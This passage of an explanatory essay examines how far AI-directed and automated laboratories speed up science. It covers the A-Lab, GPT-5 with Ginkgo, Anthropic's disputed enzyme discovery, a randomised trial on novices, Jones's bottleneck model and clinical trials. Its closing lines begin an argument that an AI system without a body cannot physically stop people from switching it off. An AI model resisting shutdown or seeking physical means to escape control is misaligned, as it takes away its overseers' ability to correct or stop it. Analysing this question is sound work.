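In November 2023, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley, California, described a more ambitious system in *Nature*, the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders. Its software picks ingredients and temperatures, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray machine measures the product. If the product contains too little of the target material, the software tries another recipe.

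The A-Lab's targets came from databases of computed crystals, including one from Google DeepMind, the developer of GNoME. Over 17 days of continuous work, the lab tried to make 58 materials and reportedly succeeded with 41, or 71%. It made 35 of these from recipes that software had proposed by analogy with published ones. For the other six, the first recipes had failed completely, and the system used its own results to find better ones.

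Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that it had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with randomly mixed atoms, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri pointed out in GNoME's list. Ordered and mixed versions of a crystal can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software had not accounted for the mixed ones.

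Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the project had still shown what an automated laboratory could do. Both points can be right. The robots mixed, heated and measured hundreds of samples, and that is valuable in itself. But the A-Lab relied on its own software to interpret the results, and a flaw in that interpretation affected every round. People had chosen the targets and machines did the physical work, so the weak point was the software's interpretation. Experts outside the project found the problem from the published data, without handling the samples.

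This suggests that automated experiments still require careful interpretation, and may require more of it, because mistakes accumulate faster. It also suggests that a system without a body could contribute a great deal here, since the error was in the analysis, not the handling.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 reactions

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran the largest published demonstration of a language model combined with an automated laboratory. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. The usual method uses a mixture of the working parts of cells and chemicals that supply energy and building materials. Small changes to the recipe can greatly affect how much protein it produces.

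According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 and a robotic lab together designed the experiments, ran them, analysed the data and formed new hypotheses. R&D World says GPT-5 did the analysis and reasoning, while Ginkgo's robotic equipment handled the liquids, kept the mixtures warm and measured how brightly they glowed. The project tested 36,000 mixtures over six months, or about 200 a day. *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%* reports that this took six rounds and 580 plates, which are trays that hold many small samples.

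The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 per gram, compared with an earlier record of $698, according to SynBioBeta. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. Cost per litre is cost per gram times grams per litre, so if both figures describe the same mixture, a litre cost about 0.60 × 1.27 = 0.76 times as much as before. The reduction of about 40% in cost per gram would then come partly from a mixture that was about 24% cheaper per litre and partly from its higher yield.

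People at the two companies chose the question. The robots did most of the manual work, the machines took the measurements, and the companies reported them. The test protein glows, so a light sensor can measure the output without anyone interpreting it. This avoids the kind of dispute that followed the A-Lab's results, but it also makes the task unusually suitable for automation. Most proteins drug companies want do not glow, and a recipe that works for one protein may work less well for another. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes the project's limitations as significant.

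The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's head, Jason Kelly, credits the machines' constant work and the sharing of data across a hundred parallel hypotheses rather than superior intelligence. More attempts help, but with diminishing returns. If the quality of random mixtures follows a bell curve, the best of 360 will typically be about three standard deviations above the average, and the best of 36,000 about four. To get much further, a system has to choose better mixtures to test.

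According to the same summary, an ordinary laboratory spends 95% of its money on people, space and equipment, whereas an automated one spends 90% on chemicals and gets ten times as much data per dollar. The percentages would allow an even larger gain. An experiment that costs $100 in an ordinary laboratory would use $5 of chemicals. If those chemicals made up 90% of the cost in an automated laboratory, the same experiment would cost about $5.60, or about one-eighteenth as much. But Kelly sells automated laboratory services, and such savings depend on keeping expensive machines busy with experiments they can do.

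OpenAI's own post, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), argues that iteration, the repeated cycle of trying something and learning from it, is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that automated laboratories remove this constraint. That is plausible for experiments like the one in the post. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set a much higher standard in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025). They rank research systems from Level 0, where people work without AI, to Level 5, where a system makes groundbreaking discoveries in any setting without help. In April 2025 they wrote that nobody had demonstrated a system that could do both physical and computer-based research by itself across diverse fields.

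The Ginkgo project doesn't meet that standard, whose levels combine independence with range. Ginkgo's laboratory had a good deal of independence, but only within a very small range of tasks. A person at the bench is usually less independent but more versatile. She may need a supervisor's advice every day, but can switch from growing cells to repairing a pump.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

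Several people and machines contribute to such work, so it can be hard to say who made a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a result from the company's new biology laboratory, obtained "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme system, which the company called ART, occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. Its repeated stretches of DNA resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

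The search went as follows, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* and Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*:

1. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.
2. About 950 Claude agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours.
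3. They selected about 3,500 candidates, then narrowed these down to 20.
4. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.
5. The agent wrote a report, and Anthropic's scientists analysed the finding and tested it in the laboratory.

Anthropic says that the search would take an expert weeks or months. The enzyme itself was already known, as Goel notes, so Claude's apparent contribution was to recognise that the DNA around it mattered. The scientists found through experiments that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carried out all the experiments and that other scientists had not reviewed the paper.

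A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of a *New York Times* report, gives his account. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNAs connected with them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI found for itself. The group had not published this work, but Mestre had used Claude constantly for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes.

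The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported Mestre's claim that the new finding matched his team's work. Mestre told CNN, whose report Scripps News published, that he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken anything. He said information about his work might have reached the model through training, but he thought it more plausible that the search had involved more human direction and prior knowledge than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

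A third possibility is that Claude found the pattern independently in the same public data. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes a coincidence somewhat easier to believe. The agent's literature search doesn't help decide between the explanations, because a search of published papers would not have found an unpublished dissertation. Records of the training data and the agents' instructions and intermediate reasoning would be much better evidence.

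The table divides the work into parts, since the two sides disagree about only some of them.

| Part of the discovery | Who did it | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Making the public data | Other laboratories | Nothing |
| Choosing where to look | Anthropic's scientists | How detailed their direction was |
| Finding the enzymes | Earlier researchers | Nothing, though Mestre says he found them in 2022 |
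| Noticing the repeats | A Claude agent | Whether Mestre was first, and whether his work helped Claude |
| Connecting them with RNA | Claude and Anthropic's scientists | Mestre says his group did this earlier from the same data |
| Doing new laboratory experiments | Anthropic's scientists | Nothing |
| Explaining what the system does | Nobody yet | Nothing |

If Mestre is right about the dates, his group made the discovery first, while Anthropic was first to publish. Claude may still have contributed something, because a system that independently repeats several steps of a good doctoral project in a day is useful even if it comes second. It would have shown much less if it repeated them because it had absorbed the student's drafts. Comparing 21 hours with four years would be unfair to the Copenhagen group, because the 21 hours cover only the database search.

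Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, emphasizes the role of the people on Anthropic's side. In his view, four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the lead author used to work with Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He thinks such systems are very good at searching through many unproductive leads when experts direct them. An expert may spend little time on the search and still determine whether it succeeds, because someone has to know that reverse transcriptases are a promising place to look.

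### Tacit skill

In every case so far, either experienced people did the manual work or engineers had already automated it. A system that could direct anyone would have many more workers, but they would need tacit skill, the practical know-how that is hard to pass on in writing. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and the groups that built a working laser had all been in contact with people who had already made one.

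A language model can answer questions, which a published paper cannot, so it might pass on more of this know-how. Hong and colleagues tested this idea in the largest randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without language models. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to attempt five tasks that represent parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They all had safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

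The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people who had language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who didn't have them (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, a large disadvantage or no effect.

Part of the problem was that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed with the internet alone and 40% with language models. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

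The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This is a reason to expect that the models help somewhat, but it is still possible that they don't help at all. A very large effect looks unlikely for these models and these users.

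The group with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, and those with language models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates could still be due to chance. It was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that was one of many comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely.

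Some of the difficulties came from the models' advice rather than from a lack of manual skill. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not recognise the mistakes. Participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less, at least at keeping cells alive. People with and without access to the models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to show someone what healthy cells look like than to describe them. Two in five people with access never uploaded a picture to a model.

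The trial is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Most of its models came from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only when the study was more than halfway through. Later models may make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to connect the tasks into a complete project, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of such a project.

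We also can't infer much from novices about what happens when a system directs professionals. Peltz's laboratory needed only a list of promising drugs, because its members already knew how to test them. The limit the trial measured applies mostly to a system without access to trained staff. Even for such a system, the need for tacit skill may be less of an obstacle in some tasks than experts expect. More than half of the people without language models learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had thought would be hard to learn without a teacher.

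Robots would avoid the need to teach anyone, but only for work that engineers have automated. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that biology will eventually need robots that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct. He said robotics is not close to this. Anthropic is trying to get Claude to direct laboratory robots with little human help, according to one of the Korea Times' sources, but Kauderer-Abrams says the use of AI to automate laboratory work is in its "very early innings".

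## How much do physical experiments limit the speed-up?

Even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse. Amodei suggests thinking about such delays in terms of the marginal returns to intelligence, an idea he borrows from economics. The term refers to how much faster a task gets done with more or better intelligence when everything else stays fixed. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains very little by hiring more pilots, a laboratory waiting for its mice to age may gain very little from a cleverer scientist.

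### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and chemical reactions take time, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
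- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

He expects a system to find ways around most of these limits over time, since only the laws of physics are absolute. For example, it might develop a test on cells that replaces an experiment on live animals, or speed up the construction of a larger particle accelerator.

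For biology, Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times the usual rate. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology.
2. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that they depend on skill more than on long experiments.
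3. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
4. Most of them don't depend on one another, so many copies of a system could work on them at once.
5. So a large supply of talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of a hundred years in one year. Some experiments have to follow others, each takes a minimum time, and a single year would leave almost no time for setbacks.

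Steps 2 and 3 are weaker than they look. A lack of data caused part of the delay with CRISPR. In 2005, biologists found that pieces of CRISPR DNA matched the DNA of known viruses, and worked out that bacteria probably use CRISPR against viruses. They could find these matches only once laboratories had sequenced enough viruses, so a cleverer scientist in 1990 would not have had the evidence. Researchers who make several major discoveries also tend to have good equipment and large teams, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from skill.

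### Could more intelligence get around the limits?

Some readers of Amodei's essay thought his forecast was far too cautious. He imagines millions of systems somewhat more capable than the best scientists, and his critics see no reason why AI would stop improving there. They argue that such systems could put many times more intellectual work into one bottleneck than civilisation has put into any subject, and they doubt anyone could be confident that this would turn up no way around it. One suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with relying on people to carry them out. Another pointed out that a huge increase in energy production would allow enough computing to solve many problems now out of reach.

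Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish as other factors become the limit.

The critics are right that a list of limits doesn't show how restrictive each one is. Some may also matter less than they seem to. For example, builders can make a roof that keeps out rain without predicting the weather a month ahead. But most of the proposed ways around the limits are themselves physical projects, such as developing robots, building power stations and making repairs, and these would at first face the same delays. The critics' objection is therefore more convincing over a few decades than over the first few years.

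Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a short blog post, predicts slower progress than Amodei does, on the grounds that human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints will be more of an obstacle than he thinks. The post argues for this only briefly, and without numbers it is hard to say whose prediction is closer to right.

### Jones's model of research

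In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the economist Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University turns Amodei's question into a mathematical model. He treats research in a field as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, growing cells and analysing data. Three things determine how much AI speeds up the field:

- the share of the tasks that AI and other machines can do
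- how productive the machines are at those tasks
- the strength of bottlenecks, θ, which determines how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest

The rate of progress is:

progress = ζ × Z^φ × [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as how long people with a certain heart condition live. The output of task j is r(j), and the integral runs over all the tasks. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, and ζ is a constant.

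The part in square brackets, with its exponent, is a kind of average, and θ determines which kind. Suppose a field has just two tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one to a million. If θ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average, which rises to about 500,000. If θ is −1, it gives a harmonic mean, which stays just below 2 because it depends almost entirely on the task that AI didn't improve. Jones assumes θ is below zero and mostly uses −1.

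In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among tasks to maximize progress. It uses a machine only where that costs less than a person for the same output. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in American and international statistics, so Jones often sets machines' share at one-third. He notes that this overstates the share, since the remaining third also pays for buildings and materials.

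With θ = −1 and a machine share of one-third, the model gives these results:

| Change | Progress multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity at half of the existing machine tasks | 1.44 |
| Unlimited productivity at all existing machine tasks | 2.25 |
| The same, and AI also takes over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| The same, and AI also takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

The figure of 2.25 is the product of two equal effects. When θ is −1, machine tasks account for a third of what holds research back and a third of the spending. Removing that third makes research 1.5 times as fast. It also frees a third of the budget for the remaining tasks, which raises their output by another factor of 1.5. More generally, when θ is −1, the ceiling on progress is 1/x², where x is the share of present spending that goes on tasks AI can't improve. In the third row of the table, people keep 75% of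 the tasks that now take two-thirds of the money, so x is one-half and the ceiling is 4.

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, the same speed-up that Amodei forecasts for biology. Under these assumptions, AI would have to take over at least about half of the research tasks that people do now, however capable it was. The more tasks it took over beyond that, the less productive it would need to be at each. If it took over 60% of people's tasks, it would need to be about 100 times as productive as machines are now, and at 80%, about 10 times as productive.

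Amodei describes his powerful AI as a virtual biologist that would perform, direct or improve nearly everything biologists do. Including "direct" is a problem because a system that tells a technician which cells to grow has taken over the planning, but the technician still has to grow them. A system could therefore direct all the world's biology and still leave half of the tasks to people.

### Two illustrative fields

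Jones expects enormous gains in fields where nearly all of the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics, and perhaps modest ones where experiments are a large part of it, such as drug development. His general formula gives the multiple for any mixture:

multiple = [λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here λ is how many times more productive machines become, s is their present share of spending, γ is the share of tasks they already do, and ρ is the fraction of the tasks people do now that people keep. When θ is −1, b is ½.

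Consider a laboratory science in which machines already do half of the tasks and people keep 60% of theirs. If machines become 100 times as productive, λ^(−b) is 0.1. The calculation is:

- Machine tasks: 0.1 × ⅓ × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.5 ≈ 0.047
- Human tasks: 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4
- Multiple: (0.047 + 0.4)^(−2) ≈ 5

The table compares this with a field closer to mathematics, in which people keep only 5% of their tasks.

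| | People keep 5% | People keep 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Machines 100 times as productive | about 103 | about 5 |
| Ceiling with unlimited productivity | 900 | 6.25 |

The 5%, the 60% and the figure of one-half for the tasks that machines already do are all assumptions. They illustrate how the marginal returns to intelligence can differ between fields. Going from machines that are 100 times as productive to infinitely productive ones raises the rate of progress by only about a quarter in the laboratory science, but makes progress almost nine times as fast in the other field.

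Both results are probably too high for any field that relies on equipment. In the formula, AI makes every machine more productive, including freezers, centrifuges and microscopes, but a language model can't make a centrifuge spin 100 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the existing machine tasks, the ceilings would fall from 900 to 25 and from 6.25 to about 3.1 under the rule for x.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well each can remove the bottleneck in checking results, with formal and theoretical fields probably first. To quantify this, Jones suggests using AI benchmarks that break research into small steps. One of them, PaperBench, divides the work of replicating 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best system at the time scored about 21%. A similar breakdown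 for a laboratory science would have to include the manual work.

### How far can we trust the model?

The value of θ matters a great deal. Jones takes −1 from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. But they estimated it from differences between researchers, and how far a brilliant scientist can make up for a weak colleague may be a poor guide to how far a brilliant planner can make up for a slow incubator.

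Other areas of the economy may have weaker bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with equipment, which corresponds to a θ of about −0.4. The table shows how the results for the two illustrative fields change with θ. In each pair, the first number is for machines 100 times as productive and the second is the ceiling.

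| θ | People keep 5% | People keep 60% |
|---|---|---|
| −½ | 192 and 27,000 | 8.0 and 15.6 |
| −1 | 103 and 900 | 5.0 and 6.25 |
| −2 | 63 and 164 | 3.7 and 4.0 |

The maximum speed-up for the field that people have mostly left depends so heavily on θ that the figure is almost meaningless. The model is more useful for the laboratory science, where the figures vary much less.

Jones also argues from experience that bottlenecks are strong. He says his computer takes a minute to do the matrix calculation behind one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has sped up far less than that. Likewise, AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein structures without speeding up drug design much overall. These examples show that making one task nearly free seldom transforms a field, but they are weak evidence about θ. If a task takes 2% of the spending,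 making it free speeds up research by about 4% when θ is −1 and about 6% when θ is −½, a difference too small to detect.

A bigger problem for questions about speed is that the model measures progress per dollar. In the model, a laboratory can always get more out of a slow task by spending more on it. A real laboratory can buy more mice but can't make them age faster. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of work, each with one week of thinking and three weeks of experiments, for a total of 40 weeks. If the thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over 30 weeks.

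Suppose that better choices of experiment also halve the number of rounds. The project then takes about 15 weeks, so good judgement has saved about one and a half times as much time as fast thinking. Ross King's experiment-choosing software is an extreme case, because it cost about a hundredth as much as random choice. Jones's model doesn't represent such savings well, because it assumes a fixed list of tasks. A cleverer system might remove some tasks, for instance by replacing a test with a simulation, but it might also add some, such as checking the simulation.

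Running a hundred projects in parallel, each on a different disease, can raise the total rate of discovery a hundredfold, but each project takes as long as before. This is why Amodei finds a thousand years of progress in a decade easier to believe than a hundred years of progress in a single year. Parallel work also helps a patient much less if treating her disease depends on a long chain of discoveries.

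Jones's multiples describe the initial jump in progress. If φ is below 1, as evidence on economic growth and computer chips suggests, further proportional gains get harder as a field advances, and part of the jump fades. The wider economy may face a similar bottleneck, because industries that improve slowly come to dominate its growth.

Even a small speed-up would matter a great deal over time. Jones gives the example of productivity growth rising from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, about 1.44 times the old rate. Over 150 years, that would multiply living standards by almost 50, compared with about 15 at the old rate.

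### Clinical trials

Drug development faces most of Amodei's limits. The body responds at its own pace, patients differ in ways that are hard to predict, and the law requires evidence. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US drug regulator's figures for the three phases of human testing.

| Phase | People | Duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
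| 2: signs that it works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3: confirmation at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

So far, AI has sped up the work before these trials the most. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI can shorten early discovery by 30% to 40%, but that developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, including four before the first trial. Cutting those four years by 40% would reduce the total to 10.4 years. Even if the work before the first trial took no time, the drug would still take eight years.

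Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, still needs years of human testing, although its developer, Insilico Medicine, says that AI both identified its target and designed the molecule. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, the Phase 3 trial began giving patients the drug in 2026. It will treat 320 people at 47 sites in China for 52 weeks each, and should run until the end of 2029. Each patient's treatment therefore takes about a third of the trial's length. Much of the rest probably goes on finding patients, who join at different times, and on analysing the results. Better organisation could shorten that part, but shortening the year of observation would require a measure other than lung decline over a year.

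Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The arithmetic supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual level of significance, each of two groups needs about this many patients:

n ≈ 16 × σ²/Δ²

If a drug shifts the average outcome by 0.3 standard deviations, its trial needs about 356 people in total. A drug with twice the effect needs only about 89, so trials could be much smaller if AI found much more effective drugs.

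A very effective drug needs as much evidence of safety as a weak one, although doctors may accept more risk for a fatal disease. By the same rule that applies to testing robots, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a particular side effect to be 95% confident that it will affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

Amodei cites the mRNA Covid vaccines as an example of fast trials. He says they won approval in nine months and could arguably have won it in about two, and he thinks a year from start to finish would be compatible with his forecast. But those trials were quick partly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months. An equally good vaccine against a rare infection would have taken far longer to test. Drugs against ageing are among the slowest to test, because ageing takes decades. Amodei hopes for reliable early signs of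 ageing that researchers could measure instead, but they would first need long studies to show that those signs predict how long people live.

### Fewer failed trials

AI could also reduce the number of drugs tested for each one approved, even if no trial became shorter. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human testing and regulators approve about 12% of candidates. At that rate, companies test about eight drugs for each one approved. If better predictions doubled the approval rate, they would test about four.

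The evidence that AI has improved these odds is mixed. According to City News Service, a 2024 analysis found that 80% to 90% of drugs from AI-focused companies passed Phase 1, well above average, but only about 40% passed Phase 2, roughly the same as other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable Phase 2 success rate of 45%, against 29% for the whole industry. Both comparisons rest on little data. In a group of 20 drugs, the gap between 45% and 29% would be about three drugs. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, who has an incentive to claim an advantage, said that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate, because too few had finished late-stage trials.

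*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a perspective article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", according to Primack and Rychlewski (2026) in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. AI has become good at finding drug candidates, but like other drugs, they run into difficulty in Phase 2, where they have to be shown to work in large and varied groups of patients. One of the perspective article's authors wrote in the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology publication, that AlphaFold succeeded in a field whose data suited AI unusually well. The data are much poorer for most of the questions that determine whether a drug helps patients.

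Some companies try to predict a trial's outcome by simulating it. In July 2026 the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before anyone knew the results, and five of the first six were right. It correctly predicted a disappointing result for a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy, but wrongly expected success for another Novartis drug, which targets a form of cholesterol. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so this record is encouraging but far from conclusive. The simulations take a month or less and could help a company decide which drugs to test, but a regulator would need much more evidence before accepting a simulation in place of a trial in patients. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said at an industry event that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins, but "we don't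 have good computer models for patients".

Institutions could remove some of the delay. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) notes that the process is slow by design, to protect patients, while Amodei thinks some of the bureaucracy is unnecessary. In the autumn of 2026, US regulators announced measures to speed up trials. Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that he fears AI will handle only the easy parts, such as statistics and paperwork, and not enrolling patients at hundreds or thousands of sites. A system without a body could do much of the enrolment work too, since a lot of it is negotiating, scheduling and sending messages, but it would still need hospitals to agree and patients to volunteer.

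### Measuring a real speed-up

Direct measurements would be better evidence than models, but it is much easier to measure how many experiments a laboratory runs than how much it discovers. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that one automated system can make up to 6,048 thin films a day, whereas a chemist working by hand rarely runs more than about ten organic reactions a day. The roughly 600-fold difference between these figures does not measure how much automation speeds up discovery, because making a film and running a reaction are different tasks and neither figure counts discoveries.

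*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that such ratios can rise while the number of confirmed findings per unit of resources falls. A laboratory could raise its ratio by running more instruments in parallel, switching to an easier test, measuring a stand-in for what it wants to know, or leaving out the hours people spend on setup. Suppose a laboratory goes from ten careful tests a day to 1,000 quick ones, and the share that lead to a confirmed finding falls from one in five to one in 500. It could truthfully report a hundredfold acceleration while still making two confirmed findings a day.

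*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that came closer to measuring researchers' actual behaviour, though not in the laboratory. It covered 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. The researchers who wrote about half of them were sent AI-written feedback. Over the next month, they posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others, which is only about one extra revision for every 200 papers because few researchers revise a preprint in any given month. The effect was concentrated among less established researchers and those outside English-speaking countries.

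The models dated from 2024, and many authors may never have opened the email, so today's systems could well have a larger effect. But revising a paper doesn't necessarily improve it, and the experiment didn't speed up any physical steps, such as growing cells. A comparable test in a laboratory science would randomly assign AI help to some research groups, then measure how many of each group's findings other laboratories confirmed and how much money and working time each group used.

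### Would broad automation matter more than research?

In an article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will add more to the economy, and even to science and technology, by automating ordinary work than by automating research. They start from US growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, to public and private research. About half came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more or better equipment, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

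This accounting probably understates the importance of research. When a factory buys a better machine, the purchase counts as capital, even if the factory bought it only because researchers had improved it. Erdil and Barnett reply that research would still contribute less than labour even if it caused all the growth in productivity that capital and labour don't explain. On that assumption, a 10% increase in research spending would raise output by about 3%, compared with about 6% for a 10% increase in labour.

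They also think that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that a system could do only six of them, such as writing papers and grant applications, by abstract reasoning alone. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks.

However, a system without a body could also do some work that requires more than abstract reasoning. The other eight tasks include planning and directing studies and investigating the causes of diseases, and such a system could do a large part of both. Only three of the eight clearly consist of handling things: working safely with toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using laboratory instruments. Suppose that every task on the list costs the same and that machines can do their share of the tasks without limit. In Jones's model with θ = −1, the ceiling on progress is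 then about 7 if people keep all eight tasks, and 49 if they keep only those three. The tasks are not equal, and several of the others include some handwork, so the true figure could lie well inside that range or even below it. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on whether partly physical tasks count as physical.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of the economic argument but expects AI research to be automated early. Its reasons are that AI researchers are expensive to employ, their field has few regulations, and one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, which isn't true of surgery. The reply adds that research on chips, weapons or AI could matter more to a country's power than the research's share of economic growth suggests. A commenter objects to measuring AI's value by its economic effects, because a cure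 for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to national output.

Erdil and Barnett expect that, even after AI can do all of a researcher's work, it will speed up science mainly by automating other jobs, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. An AI that can plan experiments around the clock is of limited use to a field with only a few suitable laboratories. Enough builders, electricians and machinists, human or robotic, could double the number of laboratories, but a system without a body can't do that work by itself.

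## Does lacking a body limit the harm an AI system could do?

An AI system that depends on people for laboratories and builders also depends on them for its own electricity and repairs. Some people find this reassuring, for roughly these reasons:

1. AI systems run on chips, power supplies and cables, which wear out and break.
2. Hardly any machines can repair these things, so people do it.
3. A system without hands can't physically stop anyone from switching it off, and it can't rebuild what it loses.
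4. So people keep the decisive power until robots are common, however intelligent AI becomes.

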